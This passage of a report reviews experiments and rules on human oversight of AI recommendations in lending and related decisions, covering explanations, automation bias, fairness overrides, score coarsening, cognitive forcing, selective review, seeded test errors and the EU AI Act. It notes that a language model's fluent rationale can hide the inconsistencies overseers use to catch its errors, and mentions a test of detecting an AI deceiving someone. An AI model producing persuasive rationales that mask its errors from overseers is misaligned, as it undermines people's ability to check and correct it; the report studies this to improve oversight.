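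That rule works only if wrong recommendations look inconsistent more often than right ones. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and officers override it whenever its reasons conflict. If a list of factors shows a conflict in 40% of wrong recommendations and 3% of right ones, the officers fix 40 errors and introduce 27, a net gain of 13. Now suppose a language model turns each list into a smooth paragraph, and conflicts remain visible in only 10% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones. With the same rule, the officers now fix 10 errors and introduce 9, a net gain of only 1.

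This smoothing is to be expected. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produced both its recommendation and its rationale by generating likely text, so the rationale is a plausible story that fits the recommendation and doesn't show how the model reached it. An officer who saw the joinery's rising invoices next to its low balances would have had a reason to call the owner, but there is no such clue in the earlier narrative about falling demand.

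This account also fits the finding that neutral explanations increased reliance at least as much as persuasive ones. If people respond mainly to a coherent story, a language model's explanation can convince them without pushy language, and telling the model to write in a more measured tone won't make its errors easier to see.

But the evidence that explanations helped at the lender because they exposed contradictions comes from comparing separate studies, and the lending and screening tasks differ in much more than the consistency of the explanations. The lending experiments can separate the effect of explanations from that of more information. The MIT Solve experiment can separate the effect of a rationale from that of the recommendation it comes with, and the preregistered experiment can separate the effects of neutral and persuasive prose. None of them can show why explanations helped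 at the lender.

A lender could test this with old loans whose outcomes it knows. Every evaluator would get the same files and recommendations, but the lender would randomly assign each evaluator to see a list of factors, a paragraph that included the conflicting factors, or a paragraph that left them out. If the paragraph with the conflicting factors worked as well as the list and the other paragraph didn't, the problem would be the missing factors, not the prose. Giving some evaluators two minutes per file and others ten would show whether time matters too.

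None of these studies involved overseeing a payment system, so applying the idea there is extrapolation. But similar contradictions could easily arise in advice to a bank's cash manager. An AI might recommend holding back a payment because an incoming $5 million is unlikely to arrive today, then count the same $5 million when calculating how much the bank needs to borrow. A manager who saw the assumptions behind both figures could quickly spot the conflict, but might miss it in a well-written paragraph that mentioned the $5 million only once.

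## Do overseers look at explanations and use them to correct unfair recommendations?

Most experiments on explanations show them automatically, but overseers at work can often choose not to open them. In a lending experiment that offered this choice, only about 45% of participants wanted to know why an AI had rated a borrower as risky, and those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to decline the explanation. Learning that the AI had penalized a borrower for race or gender led some people to override it. These overrides didn't necessarily correct mistakes, because an unfair recommendation can be accurate.

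### Accuracy, profit and equal treatment

Suppose a man's firm and a woman's firm have identical accounts, but women-owned firms have defaulted slightly more often in the lender's records. The model correctly estimates the chance of default at 12% for his firm and 14% for hers. If a bad loan again costs the lender $20,000 and a good one earns it $3,000, the cutoff is still a 13% chance of default, so the model recommends approving his loan and refusing hers.

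If the officer approves her loan anyway, the two owners get equal treatment, but the lender loses $220 on average (86% × $3,000 − 14% × $20,000). Such firms repay 86% of the time, so a researcher who checked decisions against repayment would usually count the override as correct. Experiments on fairness differ in whether they judge decisions by equal treatment, the lender's expected return, or actual repayment.

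### Who asks for an explanation?

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender. The loans were real, and a participant's response, if drawn at random, decided the outcome for two borrowers seeking $10,000 each. An AI rated one borrower as low-risk and the other as high-risk. According to the preregistration, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both.

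Chan planned for 2,500 participants and randomly varied how they earned their bonus. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, half the participants got a fixed 50 cents, and the other half got $1 if the loan was repaid. Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose. Before choosing, some read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and others read that it might use demographic ones. The explanation came in three versions. One described in general terms how the AI predicted risk, another added the financial reasons for the high-risk rating, and the fullest also showed what race and gender had contributed.

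Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings and about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to decline the explanation, especially when they expected it to involve race and gender.

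Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. The rating helps a participant earn the bonus, while the explanation might reveal discrimination and make the profitable choice uncomfortable. Another possibility is that people focused on a bonus skip any reading that doesn't obviously help them earn it. Chan tested this, and two results favor willful ignorance. When some participants saw profiles that listed an odd or even phone number in place of race and gender, the explanation was still extra reading but could no longer expose discrimination, and the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. The difference also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

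Still, the bonus explains only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of participants declined the explanation, and the gap between the pay groups was about nine points, so many people with no stake in repayment declined it too.

Refusing to look didn't protect people from blame. In another part of the experiment, participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation. On average, they took away 13.3% of the earnings of people whose pay depended on repayment, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. This is weak evidence of how strongly participants felt, because the plan was to charge them only one cent per dollar taken away.

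In an interview for Harvard Business School's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan suggests that people may prefer opaque systems because these can shield them from scrutiny or responsibility. Loan officers whose employers evaluate them on approvals and defaults, like those at the Chinese small-business lender, have far more at stake than a dollar. They may also have to justify their decisions to an auditor, which could instead make them want explanations. The experiment didn't include professional loan officers, so it can't show which pressure is stronger.

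### After seeing the penalty

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most people who saw this explanation still followed the AI.

Participants who overrode the AI apparently objected to its use of race and gender, whether or not this improved the prediction. They don't seem to have thought the rating was inaccurate. Chan also paid participants for good estimates of how the loans would perform, and accounting for these estimates did not change the result.

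The override was also unusually easy to make because participants could approve both loans without taking anything from the low-risk borrower or losing any of their own fixed pay. A loan officer with a fixed budget would have had to refuse another applicant to make the same override.

### An explanation that rarely changes the decision

Explanations can also help overseers use private knowledge, though people seem to overlook this. In a second experiment, unrelated to fairness, participants predicted whether a past borrower labeled high-risk by the AI had repaid. A correct prediction improved their chance of a bonus. The preregistration, Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), describes the available explanation as one line naming the main factor behind the label.

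Participants stated the most they would pay for that line. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought the explanation at that price if their bid was high enough. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the explanation is worth to them.

After their first bid for an explanation of the AI's label, participants received a free note saying that the borrower had spent a two-year employment gap in an accredited training program. The AI had learned from records in which a gap usually meant that someone had been fired, so the label was probably misleading if it was based on the gap. If it was based on something else, the note was irrelevant. Only the explanation could show which was true, so the note made the explanation more valuable, but participants' bids for it fell by 25.6%.

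The joinery example shows why the bids should have risen. Suppose the model labels the joinery too risky without giving a reason, and the officer already knows that the spring dip came from the hotels' new payment terms. The chance that the dip was the main reason for the label is one in ten. If it was, the true risk of default is 5%; if not, it is 30%.

Without an explanation, the officer's best estimate of the default risk is 27.5% (10% × 5% + 90% × 30%), so the officer refuses the loan and the lender earns nothing. With an explanation, the officer still refuses nine times out of ten but approves the tenth loan, which earns the lender $1,850 on average (95% × $3,000 − 5% × $20,000). The explanation is therefore worth an average of $185 per file. An officer who didn't know about the hotels would see the dip as a real warning and refuse every time, so the explanation would be worth nothing.

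Participants may have felt that they already had what they needed from the note. When Chan walked people through the two cases, their bids rose by 23.7%. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so boredom could explain part of the fall in the other group's bids, but not why guidance reversed it. However, in giving the guidance, Chan came close to telling people that the explanation was worth more. The rise shows that they could follow the reasoning, but not whether they would apply it to the next file.

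Applying this to payment systems is extrapolation. But if a cash manager knows that a client is buying a building today, and an AI flags the client's $50 million payment, the manager has good reason to ask whether the size or the unfamiliar destination triggered the flag.

### When a biased model gives respectable reasons

Chan's fullest explanation showed a penalty for race and gender, but explanations of many biased models would not make the bias so obvious. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested what happens when the same biased recommendations come with different explanations.

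In one study, 600 online participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI's recommendations were right for eight of the biographies. The other six were wrong in ways that followed gender stereotypes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group of participants saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third group saw the recommendations with gendered words highlighted, such as pronouns and "husband". The highlights came from two real models that gave the same answers for all 14 biographies, so their recommendations were equally biased in this set.

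| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1–5) | – | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between female and male professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

Participants who saw explanations with job-related words thought the AI was fairer and overrode it less often than those who saw gendered words (*p* = 0.005). They also corrected slightly fewer errors overall than participants who saw no explanation, but this difference could be chance (*p* = 0.097). The difference was clearer for biographies of men, where they left more male teachers misclassified as professors (*p* = 0.011).

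Gendered words prompted more overrides and halved the gap in the table's last row, but accuracy didn't improve. Participants had become more willing to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one. For example, suppose people mistake 41 of 100 female professors and 22 of 100 male professors for teachers. If they start overriding recommendations in ways that counter stereotypes, those figures might become 36 and 27. The gap would shrink from 19 points to 9, but the total would still be 63 errors.

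Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. The ratio of right overrides to wrong ones was about the same at every rating. Participants rated the AI after the task, so some may have rated it as unfair partly because they had just spent several minutes disagreeing with it.

Overriding the 12 recommendations that matched a stereotype also carried little risk to accuracy in this set of biographies, because half of them were wrong. With a more accurate model, the same habit would replace more right answers with wrong ones.

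A lender can't solve this problem by removing race and gender from its model. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found signs that a risk score that used neither was still inaccurate in different ways for different groups. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers paid too little and women paid too much. The lender withheld the score, so the researchers approximated it. A feature attribution for any of these loans would have shown no penalty for race or gender. The aims also conflict here, because correcting the score would lower women's rates but raise Black borrowers' rates.

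Other facts can stand in for gender. If a model marks down graduates of a particular university, an officer needs to know who studies there to recognize a possible bias. An ordinary list of factors doesn't include this information, so the loan task in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had a separate disclosure of how university and gender were related in the synthetic data.

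### Professionals with a fair AI and a biased one

Professionals might handle a biased AI better than online participants do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received the equivalent of €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to send back to the lender. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the applicant they picked had worked faster or repaid more.

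Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or a "fair" AI that used neither. The fair lending model was correct about 84.5% of the time, compared with about 91.7% for the generic one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data.

Professionals with the generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much gender and nationality counted for or against each applicant. They still followed the AI as readily as professionals with the fair one did, though neither group followed it much. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following either AI.

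That was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals working without an AI favored women. Those advised by the generic AI, which strongly favored men, favored men too, while those advised by the fair AI showed no gender bias but were still biased over nationality. Professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so human review didn't remove the generic AI's bias, nor did the fair AI stop professionals' own biases from affecting their choices.

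Every participant who had an AI saw explanations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. But a visible gender penalty and an explicit warning weren't enough to make professionals follow the biased AI less than the fair one. Chan's participants, by contrast, overrode recommendations more often when they saw a penalty. This may be because they could approve both borrowers, while the professionals had to turn someone down. For the professionals, resisting the AI's bias could mean choosing the applicant with the worse predicted performance and earning less themselves.

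Interviews with 13 of the professionals point to another reason. They saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI's recommendations. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, says that professionals often put company interests before fairness. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds that overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it fits their organization's norms and objectives.

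Human involvement can make results fairer in other settings. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study in which recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than an AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. These recruiters could add people the AI hadn't suggested, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment could only choose between two options. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, gender bias was also lower when people worked with the algorithm.

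### What counts as a correction?

These experiments measure different things, so a success in one could be a failure in another:

| Experiment | What counts as a correction | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, real loans | Approving both borrowers when the AI favored one | Equal treatment, at the expense of expected profit |
| Chan, employment gap | Predicting repayment correctly despite a misleading label | Accuracy |
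| Schoeffer and colleagues, overrides | Replacing a wrong occupation with the right one | Accuracy |
| Schoeffer and colleagues, gender gap | Making errors about men and women more equally often | Equal treatment |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Giving gender and nationality less influence on who gets chosen | Equal treatment |

If an overseer approves a loan to the woman whose firm has a 14% chance of default, the decision counts as an override in favor of equal treatment by the standard of Chan's loan experiment, whether or not she repays. Schoeffer and colleagues would check whether she repaid, and separately whether wrong refusals fell more often on women than on men. Gaudeul and colleagues' method can't be used to assess her loan alone, because it tests for a pattern across many choices.

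If a lender tells its officers to correct unfair recommendations without defining "unfair," the officers have to choose between these standards themselves. If it also pays them more when loans are repaid, they have a reason to refuse her and, Chan's evidence suggests, a reason not to open the explanation.

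## Which ways of presenting recommendations help people catch errors?

A lender can change what loan officers see, when they see it and which cases they review without changing its model. Several such changes have improved decisions in experiments, but often by making people more likely to follow good advice, not by helping them catch bad advice. Only one of the experiments below used professionals whose decisions could be checked against real outcomes, and it mainly tested the effect of showing loan specialists a category instead of a score.

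### A category in place of a score

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes dividing a model's score into a few categories at carefully chosen thresholds. For example, a loan officer might see only that an applicant's chance of repaying is above 50%, rather than the exact figure of 60%.

With two categories, the best threshold is approximately the score at which someone who knew nothing else about the applicant would switch from refusing to approving:

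threshold = loss from a default ÷ (loss from a default + gain from a repaid loan)

If the loss from a default equals the gain from a repaid loan, the threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. It rises to 87% if a default costs $20,000 and a repaid loan earns $3,000.

This is only approximate because moving the threshold changes both which applicants get a "yes" and which officers follow the message. A "yes" above a higher threshold is stronger evidence, so it can sway different officers. The simple formula works well if small changes to the threshold barely affect who follows the message, and if the cases where officers follow it are typical of all cases.

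Removing detail can't help an officer who weighs evidence perfectly, but it can help one who gives the model too little weight. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. From the file, the officer puts one applicant's chance of repaying at 40%. The model has already used everything in the file and puts it at 60%, so the right decision is to approve. But the officer gives the model's evidence only half its proper weight, which means using the square root of its strength:

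| What the officer sees | Strength of the model's evidence | Strength the officer gives it | Officer's final estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" | 1.5 | 1.2 | 45% | Refuse |
| "Above 50%" (80% of this group repay) | 4 | 2 | 57% | Approve |

The category helps because it groups this applicant with applicants who have much higher scores, but it can hurt those applicants for the same reason. If the model's score were 99% and the officer's own estimate were 20%, the exact score would raise the officer's estimate to 71% and lead to an approval, while "above 50%" would raise it to only 33%. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how common each kind of case is.

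Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 US loan specialists who had an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real past applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time. The decisions were hypothetical, but each correct one earned 10 cents. Every specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions:

| What specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
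|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists did four percentage points better with the threshold of 50, which the theory recommended, than with the full score, and six points better than with no AI. Accounting for differences between the applications reduced the lead over the full score to about three points. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with this threshold than with the full score. With the other two thresholds, they did no better than with no AI, so simplicity alone wasn't enough to improve their decisions.

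This is strong evidence that coarsening can improve decisions, but little evidence about whether it helps people catch errors. The model had every fact that the specialists saw, so they could correct it only by luck. On its own, it would have been right 82% of the time. The category helped mainly by stopping specialists from refusing applicants who would have repaid. An officer who has called the joinery about its hotels has information that the model lacks. The new contract might justify overriding a score of 48% but not one of 5%, and an officer who sees only "below 50%" can't tell which it is. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information that the AI lacks.

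The benefit also varied between people. Compared with no AI, the threshold of 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both groups did about equally well without it. The researchers predict that giving each specialist a personal threshold would add another 2.5 points on average. The AEA RCT Registry (2025) lists a planned follow-up trial to test this on 200 to 300 loan specialists. But people may not choose the format that suits them. When the original 149 participants could pick, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted a category and 35 wanted no AI.

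*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found no gain from categories in an experiment on fact-checking. About 2,000 online participants judged whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were right 72.5% of the time when the AI gave one of only three possible probabilities and 72.3% when it gave its exact estimate. Unlike the loan specialists, these participants were amateurs, and they could look things up, so they often knew something the AI didn't. Either difference might explain why less precise estimates helped the loan specialists but not them.

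### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick judgments so that they think a case through. Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. With AI advice, the aim is to counter automation bias.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced the idea to research on AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

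| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that forcing also lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which canceled most of the gain.

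With a more accurate model, forcing could lose more right decisions than it adds. If the effects stayed the same and the model was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, forcing would add 19 right decisions where the model was wrong and lose 45 where it was right. A lender might still accept that trade if the 19 were bad loans that would each have lost $20,000 and the 45 were loans to sound firms that would each have earned $3,000.

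The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple pause.

The evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing was mixed in this experiment. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were under 0.2 points on a five-point scale and could be due to chance. The clearer pattern was that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, or just that people think less of an AI when they notice its mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and warns that too much friction can add mental load and make people perform worse.

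Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Both groups improved about equally at choosing the right ingredient.

Dreyfuss and Hoong later tested a mild version of this with loan specialists, who usually read the application and estimated the chance of repayment before they saw the AI's message. In a random tenth of cases, the specialists gave an estimate only at the end, and in a separate random tenth, they saw the AI's message first. Neither change systematically affected their decisions. A tenth of the cases may be too few to reveal a small effect, and specialists may have formed a view even when they weren't asked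 for one. Still, the result gives lenders little reason to expect much from asking specialists for an estimate first.

Recording officers' first judgments would also let a lender measure how its model influences them, which the Chinese small-business lender can't do. However, one extra minute per file would add more than eight hours over 500 files, and in most experiments people stick to their first answers even when the advice is right.

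### Splitting the advice

A model can show its intermediate conclusions as well as its overall recommendation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half saw only its overall verdict, while the other half also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

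Splitting the advice made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. People accepted right advice 74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9% (*p* = 0.040). Written explanations made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without them, 37.7% with them).

Seeing the two partial verdicts agree made participants more likely to follow the overall advice, but seeing them disagree made no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. In a real system, agreement might well indicate accuracy, and following it would then do less harm. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict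 means for the AI's reliability.

This result suggests that seeing conflicts among a model's reasons doesn't always help people catch errors. Evaluators at the Asian microlender seemed to benefit from seeing such conflicts, but the car buyers ignored them. The evaluators could look up facts that might explain a conflict. If the photographs suggest that a car's price is fair but the mileage suggests it isn't, a buyer still has to decide which to rely on.

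Another option is to put the underlying evidence next to the advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the two documents behind each verdict one click away. Participants said the documents were their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used them less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. These findings concern what people found useful rather than how many errors they caught, but they suggest that an officer reading about low balances in March should have the bank statement on the same screen.

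### Splitting the task

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (May 2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared two ways of helping people with the 122 test questions on which an AI model was least confident. The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and online participants who were not experts.

In one condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly on questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. It rose by only 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Showing a second answer therefore does little to help people catch errors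 if they assume it is less likely to be right.

In the other condition, the model broke each question into about nine smaller questions and answered them. It sent the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them, to a person and then combined all the answers. Xu and colleagues found no sign that this delegation helped only when the model was right.

How well delegation works depends on how the model splits up the task, though. Delegation raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from only a small number of questions. Delegation didn't help with detecting deception, apparently because the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the task. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model wrote questions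 about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

A lending model could make the same mistake. It might prompt the joinery's loan officer to confirm the spring balances, debt and years in business. The officer could answer all three questions correctly without learning about the hotels. The lender could guard against this by adding its own question to every file, such as "What might explain the factor that lowered the score most?"

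### Sending only some cases to people

In selective review, the AI decides cases when its confidence is high, and the rest go to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking experiment. The AI decided alone when its estimated probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%. The cutoffs were slightly different in a variant where people didn't see the AI's estimate.

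| Who decided | Right decisions | Reviewer time per statement, averaged over all statements |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Selective review took people less than half the time of reviewing everything with the AI's help, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. People were more accurate than the AI only where its confidence was low. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Where its confidence was high, they did worse than the AI alone. Showing them the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made almost no difference.

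GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, the best design would still send some statements to people but would barely improve on letting the AI decide everything.

Selective review also requires a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's confidence to choose between its answers and people's, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On deception, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

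To see what selective review gains and misses, suppose a lender's model makes 500 recommendations a day and gets 50 of them wrong. Five officers have six hours each to review them, or 1,800 minutes in total. They can spend 3.6 minutes on every case, or 18 minutes on each of the 100 cases where the model is least confident. Suppose those 100 cases contain 30 of the 50 errors. At 18 minutes per case, the officers correct 60% of the errors they see, compared with 30% at 3.6 minutes. They also wrongly override 10% of the correct recommendations they see, compared with 4%, because uncertain cases are harder to judge.

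| | Review all 500 | Review the 100 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 3.6 | 18 |
| Errors that officers see | 50 | 30 |
| Errors fixed | 15 | 18 |
| Errors introduced | 18 | 7 |
| Right decisions in 500 | 447 | 461 |

Selective review performs better overall, but officers never see the 20 errors the model made confidently. If they had reviewed everything, they would have fixed about six of those. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 100 reviewed cases would contain only ten errors. Officers would fix six and introduce nine new ones, and the other 40 errors would go unseen. The lender can check for this by also sending officers a few randomly chosen cases each day in which the model was confident.

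Some confident recommendations deserve review because a mistake would be expensive. Suppose the errors officers fix are bad loans, which cost $20,000 each, and the errors they introduce are refusals of sound firms, which cost $3,000 each. Reviewing an uncertain case is then worth $3,390 on average (30% × 60% × $20,000 − 70% × 10% × $3,000). Reviewing a confident recommendation is worth only $315, because just 5% of them are wrong. If costs rise in proportion to loan size, officers should review a confident approval instead of an uncertain case only when its loan is at least about 11 times as large.

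*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) connects selective review with coarsening in a theoretical model. Opening a review has a fixed cost, so the advice should mainly signal whether a review is worthwhile, and fine differences in the score matter less. The best advice may put applicants from either side of the approval cutoff in the same category, like the yellow band in the German banks' traffic-light system.

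In a payment system, an AI might release routine payments and refer unusual ones to a cash manager. This suggestion is extrapolated from fact-checking and invented loan figures. The manager would not see payments that the AI handled wrongly but with high confidence.

### Known errors and feedback

A lender can test its reviewers by mixing in cases it already knows the answer to. For example, it could take an old loan that defaulted, attach a recommendation to approve it, and see whether the officer objects. None of these researchers tested seeded errors, so the argument for using them is theoretical.

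Seeding lets the lender estimate the correction rate directly. If each of the five officers gets one seeded error a day, and each takes 3.6 minutes to review, the total is 18 minutes a day, or 1% of their reviewing time. After 60 working days, an officer who caught 24 of 60 would have a correction rate of 40%, give or take about 12 points. The lender could measure the false override rate in the same way, by seeding old cases with right recommendations. Seeding might also keep officers alert when a model is so accurate that real errors are rare.

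Seeded files have the usual limits of old cases, since officers can't call the applicants and nobody knows whether those who were refused would have repaid. A crudely altered recommendation may be easier to spot than the model's real mistakes, which would make officers seem better at catching errors than they are. Officers who expect planted errors may also override more correct recommendations. In a payment system, a test payment that slipped through would move real money, so the operator would need to run the tests on a copy of the system.

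Seeded cases can also give officers immediate feedback. In the pooled experiments, feedback seemed to make explanations more useful, but no study had varied it at random. The fact-checking experiment can't show whether feedback has this effect, because every participant saw the right answer after every statement. Even with feedback on a few dozen cases, participants were overconfident. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

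Officers need different feedback depending on the mistake they are making. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the fact-checkers would have gained 1.7 points of accuracy if they had stopped overrating their own information, but only 0.1 points if they had weighed the AI's estimate correctly. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment instead gave the AI too little weight. Officers who overrate their own information would probably benefit most from seeing how their overrides turned out, while those who give the AI too little weight would need to see how often it had been right.

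## Do the rules on human oversight ask for what works?

Rules on human oversight mostly require institutions to appoint a capable person and give that person the power to step in. The main EU and US texts don't require evidence that the person fixes more harmful errors than they introduce. A lender could collect that evidence, for example by mixing old loans with known outcomes into the files its officers review.

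### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 covers how people oversee them. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

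- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output;
- halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

*Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the institution that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

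According to the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the high-risk list includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, not companies), except those that detect financial fraud. The joinery's loan would therefore probably fall outside this category if the firm is a company. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which draws on draft guidelines, gives consumer loans and mortgages as examples of what the category covers. The page places valuing collateral, monitoring existing loans and lending to investors against their securities outside it. A clearing house's margin model, which sets collateral for member firms, doesn't seem to belong in this category either.

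A lender can't avoid the rules just by having an officer sign off on each score, because the Commission's examples include scores that only support a person's decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the same approach applies to hiring under the draft guidelines, where the system's actual influence matters more than who formally decides.

None of this applies to credit scoring yet. The rules were due in August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the date, cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning.

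Many existing models may remain outside the Act for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders often retrain their models, so whether the Act covers them could depend on whether regulators consider retraining a significant design change.

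### Banking guidance in the United States, Singapore and Europe

On April 17, 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new guidance, SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators won't criticize a bank simply for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

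The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It also recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes. But it is mostly about checking models. It treats the people who use the output mainly as a source of feedback, and advises them to understand the model's limitations and supplement its output with other information.

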